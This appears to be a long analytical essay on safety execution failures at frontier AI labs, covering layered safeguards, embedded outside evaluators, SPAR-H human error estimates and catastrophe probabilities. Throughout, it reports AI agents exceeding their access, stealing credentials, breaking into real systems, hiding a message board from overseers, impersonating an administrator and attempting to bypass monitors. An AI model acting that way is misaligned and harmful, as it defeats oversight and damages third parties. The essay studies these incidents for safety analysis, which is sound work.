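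Extra safeguards can also hide faults. Reason wrote that elaborate defenses make a system "opaque to those who control it". If a lab's final data filter catches everything that an earlier one misses, nobody may learn that the earlier filter is broken until the final one also fails. Reason added that managers with a bad safety record may point to the safety devices they have installed and blame careless workers.

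A new safeguard such as chain-of-thought monitoring could create a new hazard at a lab. The monitor has to read the model's reasoning, but the reward must not depend on that reasoning. Adding a monitor to training gives another program access to the reasoning, and one wrong connection could feed the monitor's verdict into the reward, as Baker and colleagues did deliberately.

Leveson and colleagues reply that backups protect against random failures of individual parts, provided that the parts are loosely coupled, but not against a design error that every copy shares. A lab that runs the same monitor on two servers is better protected against a server crash, but both copies will miss any trick that the monitor can't recognize.

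A different kind of safeguard can help more than another of the same kind, even if it is much less reliable. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and share a tenth of their failures, both fail together 1 time in 925. Adding a third of the same quality with the same shared weakness lowers this to 1 in 999, while adding an independent one that fails 1 time in 10 lowers it to about 1 in 9,250. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over more dependable ones that fail when the others do.

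Using three different kinds of monitor costs money, and it doesn't remove Perrow's objection, because the lab has to understand and maintain all three. Separation can also go too far, as when OpenAI's teams each had only part of the evidence before the Hugging Face breach. A lab should keep its safeguards independent enough that one fault doesn't disable several of them, but send all their warnings to the same people.

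### Outside evaluators as an independent layer

Outside evaluators have their own managers and no product to launch, so they look like good candidates for an independent layer. Most used to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also can't reveal the many risks that depend on a lab's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use of a model.

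In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting evaluators who would check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine its training processes. This comes close to an audit for execution failures. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they work in company offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

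Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much such a right can matter. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

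METR's access still revealed uncertainty that Anthropic had left out of its public statement. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which matched the public statement. The private version described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said that a factor above 2 was plausible.

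METR's independence is open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. People who share friends and an office may also share assumptions, which is one of the common causes of failure that an outside layer is supposed to avoid, though social ties don't show that METR has softened a finding. METR also plans to assess OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both companies.

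OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. They will study training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

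The terms for Transluce are narrower. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment, may use some of its own tools, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could therefore learn of a problem that the public report has to omit.

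OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary program but concludes that it falls short of the promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The tightest limits are on assessors' conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to speak to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo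 can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But the current limits restrict the evidence most useful for finding an execution failure. An assessor working under these terms in early July might have found the agents' message board in the transcripts, but would have had to talk to the right employees to learn who at OpenAI already knew about it.

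## Estimating a lab's error rate with human reliability analysis

Interviews with a lab's staff can show how a past error happened, but managers also need to know how often to expect future errors. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating this. Its main result is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions.

### From THERP to SPAR-H and IDHEAS

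Human reliability analysis comes from nuclear risk assessment. To estimate how likely an accident is, analysts list the sequences of failures that could cause one and work out the probability of each. They get failure rates for pumps and valves from maintenance records. They also need error rates for people, because operators can override working equipment, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut back the emergency cooling water.

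*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) recounts how the methods developed. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) grew out of work Alan Swain published in 1963, and its full handbook appeared in 1983. The handbook gives error rates for specific tasks, such as choosing the right display from several that look alike, and the analyst looks for the one closest to the task being assessed. This takes a lot of training, and some tasks have no good match.

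Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory released a simpler method in 1995, and the manual for its current form, SPAR-H, dates from 2005. The analyst starts from one of two general error rates and adjusts it for the working conditions, so they can at least try the method on a task that no nuclear operator performs.

The NRC has since developed a more detailed family of methods called IDHEAS. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) divides a task into noticing information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. It adjusts for 20 factors and takes its error rates from a database. Separating these functions helps to distinguish OpenAI's errors before the Hugging Face breach, which were a poor decision by the responders on June 27 and a coordination failure on July 5. SPAR-H includes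 coordination in a broad factor called work processes, which at worst doubles the error rate for thinking tasks. But SPAR-H is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How SPAR-H calculates an error rate

The analyst first splits the task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from working out what is wrong to deciding what to do, and has a base error rate of 1 in 100. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by turning a dial, and has a base error rate of 1 in 1,000. The diagnosis rate comes from THERP's figure for control room operators who have 30 minutes to identify a problem. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out, because few important tasks consist only of pressing a switch.

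Next, the analyst rates eight performance factors. A normal rating leaves the error rate unchanged, and the others multiply it. Boring and Blackman list these multipliers for diagnosis:

| Factor | Ratings that raise the error rate | Ratings that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate ×10; inadequate: certain failure | Extra ×0.1; expansive ×0.01 |
| Stress | High ×2; extreme ×5 | None |
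| Complexity | Moderate ×2; high ×5 | Obvious diagnosis ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low ×10 | High ×0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor ×5; incomplete ×20; none ×50 | Designed to aid diagnosis ×0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Poor ×10; missing or misleading ×50 | Good ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded ×5; unfit: certain failure | None |
| Work processes | Poor ×2 | Good ×0.8 |

Most of the multipliers that raise the rate come from THERP, but those that lower it are largely expert judgment, because THERP had no ready way to account for good conditions. Analysts should depart from a normal rating only if they have evidence that the factor makes a real difference to the task. Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one problem twice. If a task is hard mainly because the crew has only five minutes to do it, the analyst should give available time a worse rating and leave the complexity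 rating unchanged.

The analyst multiplies the eight factors to get a combined factor, *F*, and applies it to the base rate, *p*:

P(error) = *p* × *F*

With several bad ratings, this can give a probability above 1. The manual therefore has a correction for cases with three or more bad ratings:

P(error) = *pF* / (*p*(*F* − 1) + 1)

This correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds instead of the probability. A base rate of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99, so a combined factor of 20 makes them 20 to 99. The resulting probability can approach 1 but never exceed it. Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the simple product might exceed 1, so two analysts following different official documents can get slightly different answers.

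The analyst does this separately for diagnosis and action, then combines the two error probabilities. Either error is enough to fail the task, so the chance of failure is the sum of the two probabilities minus their product.

The last main step is to adjust for dependence, meaning that one error makes another more likely. SPAR-H takes five levels of dependence from THERP. If *P* is the chance that the second person would fail when working independently, the chance that they fail after the first person has already failed is:

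- **Zero dependence:** *P*
- **Low:** (1 + 19*P*)/20
- **Moderate:** (1 + 6*P*)/7
- **High:** (1 + *P*)/2
- **Complete:** 1

Whaley and colleagues also suggest never using an error probability below 1 in 100,000. A man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so an analyst who puts an operator's error rate that low has left out too many other ways to fail.

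### Reviewing a change to the reward code

Suppose an engineer changes the code that calculates a model's reward, and the change accidentally lets the grader read the chain of thought. A reviewer has to notice this before training starts. The multipliers below come from SPAR-H, but the ratings are illustrative, since nobody measured them at a lab:

- **Stress is high (×2)**, because the training run is due to start that evening.
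- **Complexity is moderate (×2)**, because the change affects several files.
- **Procedures are poor (×5)**, because the review checklist has an ambiguous rule about what graders may see.

The other five factors are normal, so the combined factor is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. Noticing the fault is a diagnosis task, with a base rate of 0.01. Three factors are bad, so the manual's correction applies:

P(miss) = (0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 19 + 1) = 0.20 / 1.19 ≈ 0.168

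The reviewer has about a 17% chance of missing the fault. The estimate would be 20% without the correction. Rejecting the change takes one click, so under normal conditions this action adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

The lab might then require a second reviewer. If the two worked independently, both would miss the fault 0.168 × 0.168 ≈ 2.8% of the time. But the second reviewer may see that a trusted colleague has already approved the change, and may read the same misleading description. If dependence is high, the second reviewer's chance of missing a fault the first missed is (1 + 0.168)/2, or about 58%. Both would then miss it 0.168 × 0.584 ≈ 9.8% of the time.

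| Dependence between reviewers | Second reviewer also misses it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 17% | 3% |
| Low | 21% | 4% |
| Moderate | 29% | 5% |
| High | 58% | 10% |
| Complete | 100% | 17% |

These are the probabilities of missing an existing fault, so the number of faults that reach training also depends on how many engineers introduce. If a lab makes 200 such changes a month and 1% contain a serious fault, one reviewer would miss about four faults a year. Two highly dependent reviewers would miss between two and three, and two independent reviewers would miss fewer than one.

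The choice of high dependence is disputable. *Assessing Dependency in SPAR-H* (2017) assumes that analysts shouldn't expect to apply dependence often. Whaley and colleagues agree for most pairs of errors, and want evidence that both errors came from the same misunderstanding of the situation. But they think dependence is likely when a checker stands over the operator's shoulder, the two know and trust each other, and the checker doesn't use a form. Code review is less direct, but reviewers who read the same misleading description could form the same misunderstanding. A lab could reduce the dependence by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second and giving the second a separate list of questions.

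### How well the predictions match real crews

Researchers have tested these methods by comparing their predictions with how nuclear operators performed in simulators. The NRC took part in an international study in which 14 crews handled simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, while teams of analysts used various methods to predict how often crews would fail. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao et al., 2016) made a similar comparison with four crews at an American plant's simulator. Several teams of analysts applied each method, which helped separate the method's influence from the analyst's.

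According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, analysts underestimated crews' failures in one accident scenario and overestimated them in another, and the results varied by a factor of nearly 1,000. The methods gave too little guidance and analysts filled the gaps differently, so the quality of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience.

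This can easily happen in the review task. Whaley and colleagues call a procedure "incomplete" if it lacks important information and "poor" if it is wrong or hard to use, and they admit that the two can be difficult to tell apart. An analyst who decided that the ambiguous checklist lacked a definition would call it incomplete and use ×20 instead of ×5, which would raise the estimated chance of missing the fault from 17% to 45%.

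There are also too few simulator results to test low error rates. If crews fail at a task 1% of the time, 14 crews will probably all succeed, but they would also all succeed about 8% of the time if the failure rate were 17%. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports that when no crew failed, the plausible range for the true rate still spanned a factor of about 1,000 and excluded only rates above roughly 10%. So the studies can show that a prediction is far too high or that a task analysts thought was easy is actually hard, but they can't confirm that an error rate is 1 in 1,000.

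For this reason, the researchers also ranked tasks by difficulty, using evidence such as how much crews struggled and how close they came to failing. Crews differed greatly in how they divided work, passed on information and made decisions. These differences affected how well crews did, but most analyses leave them out. Some operators also skipped or misread clear instructions, even when they had to sign off each step.

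Most methods multiply the factors, which may also be wrong. For the NRC report *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023), Baweja, Coles and colleagues asked eight experts, mostly developers of these methods, why most methods do this. The experts generally said it was historical convention. The few experiments on combined conditions, such as heat and noise, mostly suggest that the effects add rather than multiply. But most of the experts also believed that the factors influence one another, which simple addition wouldn't capture either.

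In the review task, adding the increases would give a combined factor of 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7, and so a 7% chance of missing the fault instead of 17%. Boring and Blackman, who helped create SPAR-H, write that the method "does not guarantee valid HEP [human error probability] estimates" and that analysts should check the results against a plant's own history.

### Why the numbers don't transfer directly to a lab

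A frontier lab usually has no comparable history to check against. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying human reliability analysis to AI, along with measures such as the average time between failures. The paper demonstrates its wider framework on status data from services such as OpenAI's. This data can help with outages, which users notice at once, but it wouldn't show that a grader had been reading the chain of thought.

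The methods also assume stable work. According to the NRC, one IDHEAS method covers control room crews who have trained together in set roles and are responding to a disturbance at the plant. SPAR-H treats less than about six months of relevant experience or training as low, which multiplies the diagnosis error rate by 10. If a lab rewrites its training code every few months, even its best engineers may have less relevant experience than that. Adding this rating to the review task would raise the chance of a miss to 67%. That may be much too pessimistic for a skilled programmer, but SPAR-H has no data on programmers to correct it.

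Many errors at labs also arise before anyone has a defined task to perform. SPAR-H's action rate describes slips such as pressing the wrong button. If Redwood Research guessed correctly that nobody at Anthropic was responsible for keeping the reasoning from graders, the fault lay in how the lab organized the work, and no reviewer had a specific task with a 1 in 100 chance of error. An analyst could rate the lab's work processes as poor, but doubling the estimated error rate hardly accounts for a check that nobody was assigned to make.

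SPAR-H also can't find errors that the analyst hasn't thought of. Whaley and colleagues explain that the method begins after someone has identified a possible failure and added it to a model of the plant. In the invented case of the leaked test scenarios, the analyst would first have had to realize that a conversion script could remove the canary strings. Perrow objected to relying on operator training for the same reason.

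The most misleading assumption is that extra time reduces errors. SPAR-H divides the diagnosis error rate by 100 when time is "expansive", because operators usually do better when they have longer to respond. In one Halden scenario, crews had to start emergency cooling when the water in two of the plant's three steam generators fell below a set level. Two gauges stuck just above that level as the generators emptied, but all ten crews whose results the researchers counted started the cooling no later than 25 minutes after the generators ran dry. Other alarms and readings showed the crews that something was wrong, and extra time let them work it out.

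When a fault at a lab is silent, people have no reason to use the extra time to look for it. Anthropic's exposed reasoning went unnoticed from the training of Opus 4.6 to that of the later Mythos Preview. An analyst who rated the time for the reward code review as expansive, because training lasts for weeks, would reduce the estimated chance of a miss from 17% to about 0.2%. To justify that reduction, a lab would need something that prompts people to look again, such as a scheduled inspection of random training episodes.

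### What a lab could still learn from the method

The method may be more useful for comparing improvements than for predicting an error rate. The table below applies several changes to the review task. The middle column follows the SPAR-H manual, including its correction when three factors are bad, and the last column adds the factors' effects instead of multiplying them.

| Change to the review | Chance of a miss if factors multiply | If factors add |
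|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 7% |
| Reduce stress to normal | 10% | 6% |
| Reduce complexity to normal | 10% | 6% |
| Add a highly dependent second reviewer | 10% | 4% |
| Improve the procedures to normal | 4% | 3% |
| Add an independent second reviewer | 3% | 0.5% |

Under either calculation, clarifying the checklist helps more than adding a second reviewer who trusts the first. This matters because a lab that has just missed a fault may be tempted to ask for another approval. An independent reviewer would help even more, but full independence is hard when both reviewers work on the same team.

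The choice of formula affects the order less than it affects the percentages, but the order still depends on the multipliers. Improving procedures ranks above reducing stress because SPAR-H gives poor procedures a multiplier of 5 and high stress a multiplier of 2. Those figures describe nuclear operators, and a programmer might rely less on a checklist. The simulator crews also skipped clear instructions, so better wording might not help much. Automatically removing the reasoning before grading would be better than any of these changes because it wouldn't depend on a tired reviewer.

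To replace the borrowed numbers, a lab would have to record how often people had a chance to make an error as well as how often they made one. Ten missed faults would be an error rate of 20% in 50 faulty changes but 0.2% in 5,000. For each review, the lab could record the time available, the reviewer's experience with that code, the checklist in use, and whether the reviewer had seen an earlier approval. It would also need to record faults that someone caught, because successful checks rarely lead to an incident report. The lab could model its records on *Human Event Repository and Analysis (HERA)* (Hallbert, Whaley and colleagues, 2007), a manual from the nuclear industry for coding human errors consistently so that analysts can compare them.

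Ordinary records leave out the faults that nobody finds. A lab could estimate how many there are by planting harmless, known faults in changes sent for review, while blocking them from real training. If reviewers missed 17% of the planted faults, a sample of about 200 would be enough to estimate that rate to within roughly five percentage points.

The same test would measure dependence between reviewers. Of 200 planted faults, the first reviewer would miss about 34. A highly dependent second reviewer would miss about 20 of those and an independent one about six, a large enough difference for the lab to detect. The true miss rate could be higher than the test shows, because reviewers might be more careful if they knew about the test and the planted faults would include only kinds that someone had already imagined. The results would apply only to the people tested, so a lab that let AI agents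 review its code would have to test the agents separately.

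## How likely a catastrophic execution failure is

A frontier lab is almost certain to make serious safety errors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed some in 2026. The chance that an error leads to a catastrophe is much smaller, since none has done so yet. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, or an irreversible loss of control over AI.

### From an error to a catastrophe

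Four conditions have to hold. Somebody makes a serious error, and nobody notices it in time. The error involves a model that is able to do great harm and would do it, either by itself or for a person who asks. Finally, people can't reverse the damage. The chance of all four is:

P(catastrophe) = P(error) × P(unnoticed) × P(dangerous model) × P(irreversible)

Each probability after P(error) applies only if the conditions before it hold. The table shows how the product varies with its inputs for one lab over one year, counting at most one serious error. All the inputs are invented.

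| Case | Error | Unnoticed | Dangerous model | Irreversible | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 90% | 30% | 1% | 50% | 0.14% |
| Half as many errors | 45% | 30% | 1% | 50% | 0.07% |
| Better detection | 90% | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| More dangerous model | 90% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 1.4% |
| More dangerous model that also evades people | 90% | 60% | 10% | 80% | 4.3% |

A lab that halves its errors halves its risk, but in the last row the risk is 32 times the starting figure even though the lab is no more careless than before. The conditions can get worse together because a more capable model may also be better at hiding what it does and at resisting attempts to stop it. Axios reports that during OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. A model that used such credentials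 to blind the tool would be harder to notice and to stop.

### Evidence for each condition

Labs have documented many of their own errors. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

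The same disclosure shows how long an error can go unnoticed. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic began searching on July 23, only because another company had announced a breach, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

There is less evidence on whether the models involved are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against people trying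 to shut it down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

A model must also be willing to do the harm. Anthropic saw no sign that the models in its three incidents were pursuing any goal besides the hacking exercise they had been given. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognizing that its systems were real, while a newer research model stopped once it worked this out. Anthropic cautions that three incidents can't establish a trend. The incidents do show that a model may damage real systems to finish a task, though that damage falls far short of a catastrophe. But if a person supplies the intent, the model needs only the ability, so Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in its bioweapon filters mattered even if the model had no bad intentions.

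How much of a failure people can reverse depends on what has left the lab. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. A company can replace stolen credentials, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or a stolen copy of a model's weights.

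### What incident counts can and can't show

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. That is encouraging about the monitors, but OpenAI's experience in July shows how important it is that labs apply them.

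Two more incidents were reported in the summer of 2026. In early August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a security hole in another company's service during testing. The cause was a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had also provided Anthropic's test environment, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Two days earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

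Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports from unnamed sources that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including escapes from test environments and attempts to bypass monitors. Most weren't known to have caused any harm outside the labs. Some came from company tests meant to provoke bad behavior, which METR leaves out of its list, so the change from 44 to tens of thousands doesn't mean that misbehavior increased a thousandfold.

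Companies also run so many tests, hundreds of thousands or more, that behavior occurring in 1% of them produces thousands of incidents. A rate is more useful than a count, and Anthropic's July disclosure is unusual in giving enough data to calculate one. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. But four of the six came from a single exercise whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. One bad test setup can therefore produce several incidents, and the number could vary widely from one setup to the next.

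Every count also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Of METR's 44 cases, 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may publish more than OpenAI, so these numbers don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR chose another 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests, and companies supplied the last two anonymously.

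METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or didn't report. The companies in its spring assessment could withdraw at any point without the public knowing, and could remove non-public information. An incident can also go uncounted for a long time. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point impersonating its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known of this for many months before the public did, according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* points out that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose such incidents.

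A lab will find more incidents if it improves its monitoring and fewer if it stops looking. Outsiders who don't know how hard each company looked therefore can't tell whether a rising count means the models are behaving worse or the monitoring has improved.

### How often rare disasters happened in other fields

Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so it is natural to look at industries that have had some.

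Nuclear engineers have the longest experience of predicting such accidents. In 1975, the American government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted the cores of five reactors, and wider counts add some smaller accidents at early plants. The comparison is a little unfair because the study examined only two designs, both American. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 years in total with one such accident, which had about a one-in-five chance of happening under the study's estimate.

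Nuclear plants and AI labs both depend on people correctly interpreting indirect signs of trouble, and in both, one cause can disable several safeguards, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. But a reactor's physics is well understood, and its design may not change for decades. Most reactors also have a containment building that limits the harm if everything else fails. An estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure at a frontier lab would probably be less accurate than the estimate for nuclear plants.

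The space shuttle is a better comparison for a young technology on a tight schedule. Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'. The former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI reports that NASA's limit is now a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and that the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%.

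The shuttle program could count its failures exactly because the loss of a shuttle and its crew is obvious to everyone, whereas a lab might not know that it had released a dangerous model. Shuttle flights also resembled one another far more than successive models do. The lesson that still applies to labs is that the people responsible for the schedule misjudged the risk of losing a shuttle by a factor of about 1,500, while the people closest to the hardware were nearly right.

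Biological laboratories are the closest comparison for harm that spreads. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England caught the virus and died. Laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS in the year after the epidemic ended in July 2003. The Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one. These accidents are good examples of execution failure because the laboratories knew how to contain a virus. The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk was also an execution failure.

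None of this gives a rate, because nobody has a full count of the laboratories handling dangerous pathogens or of their unreported infections. AI incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. The comparison also fails in an important way, because OpenAI's agents looked for holes in their containment, which a virus doesn't do.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose labs have released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe. If each release has the same chance *p* of causing one, the chance of 50 safe releases is (1 − *p*)^50. Statisticians commonly reject values of *p* that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.058, so the record is compatible at 95% confidence with a risk of up to about 6% per release.

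Fifty safe releases rule out only risks above about 6% per release. The actual risk could be zero, but 50 releases aren't enough to show that. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of successes. Challenger exploded on the 25th shuttle flight, and the 24 successes before it ruled out only risks above about 12%. Labs would need about 3,000 safe releases to rule out a risk above 1 in 1,000.

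Even that assumes all releases are alike. A 2023 model that couldn't have caused a catastrophe provides no evidence about models that could. The relevant number of releases is therefore probably far smaller than 50, which would make the limit correspondingly higher.

Small yearly risks also add up. If each of five labs has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that all five avoid one for ten years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 39%. That calculation assumes that the risk is constant and that the labs are independent, and neither is likely to be true:

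| Yearly risk at each of five labs | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% every year, independent | 39% |
| 1% every year, but all labs fail together or not at all | 10% |
| 1% at first, halving every year, independent | 10% |
| 0.1% every year, independent | 5% |
| 0.1% at first, growing by half every year, independent | 44% |

Shared causes make a single lab's safeguards less reliable, but causes shared across labs lower the total risk. That risk is the chance that at least one lab has a catastrophe, which is lower when the labs' failures tend to coincide. Anthropic's and Meta's accidents with the same contractor suggest that real labs fall between the first two rows.

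The last row matters most for policy. Labs that are ten times safer today can still have a higher total risk if the danger grows with each generation of models. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the 1% figure is an assumption.

### Where published judgments differ

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, has made one of the few estimates that bear directly on execution. His off-the-cuff estimate was a 10% chance that misaligned AI would cause human extinction even if alignment is easy and the techniques that work on today's models also work on superintelligence. A company might know how to align its model but skip the work because it feared a competitor would get there first. Dickens set no time limit, but spread evenly over five labs and ten years, 10% would be about 0.2% per lab per year.

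He was answering Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Hubinger had said that if labs needed only to train away easily detected bad behavior, they could still fail, but he didn't expect them to. So the two disagree mainly about P(error), here meaning the chance that a lab would neglect work it knew how to do. The recurring mistakes with chain-of-thought grading are evidence against Hubinger's view, since labs knew how to avoid those too. But the stakes were lower then, and a lab might take more care with a model that it believed could kill everyone.

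Dickens also thinks people couldn't correct a late mistake. The first steam-powered vehicle, built around 1769, had no brakes because the steam pumps before it had never needed any, and its inventor is said to have crashed it into a wall. He could repair the machine and add brakes, but Dickens argues that a developer who overlooks something comparable in a superintelligence won't have that opportunity, which amounts to setting P(irreversible) near 100%.

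Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, put that probability much lower. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, which people can and should keep under control. They expect society to adopt AI slowly in the most dangerous uses, partly because regulators insist on it, and they want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. As an example of how people adapt, they cite the new limits on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably helped send share prices plunging. Their argument also lowers P(dangerous model), since a model can do less harm if nobody has put it in charge of anything important.

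The July breach partly fits their view, since Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a model that breaks out of a lab. They also describe what they call the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Someone could accept their forecast as the most likely one and still give a catastrophe a 5% chance.

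Other critics object that labs haven't estimated any of these probabilities. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by March 2025, and found that none included any provision for estimating probabilities. They wanted each lab to estimate the chances that it would fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect one, or lack adequate protection against one. The first two are part of P(unnoticed), and the third bears on whether a dangerous model could cause harm.

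Anthropic's policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that a company could reasonably leave out a danger if it had shown that the risk was below a stated level, but not because it didn't understand the danger. Labs have since revised their policies, but a rating in words, like the one Anthropic gave Fable 5.1, is harder to prove wrong than a number.

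A number can mislead too, as the shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 did. But Feynman could attack that estimate because the managers had stated it, and Collman and colleagues would still prefer a guess that others can criticize and the lab can update.

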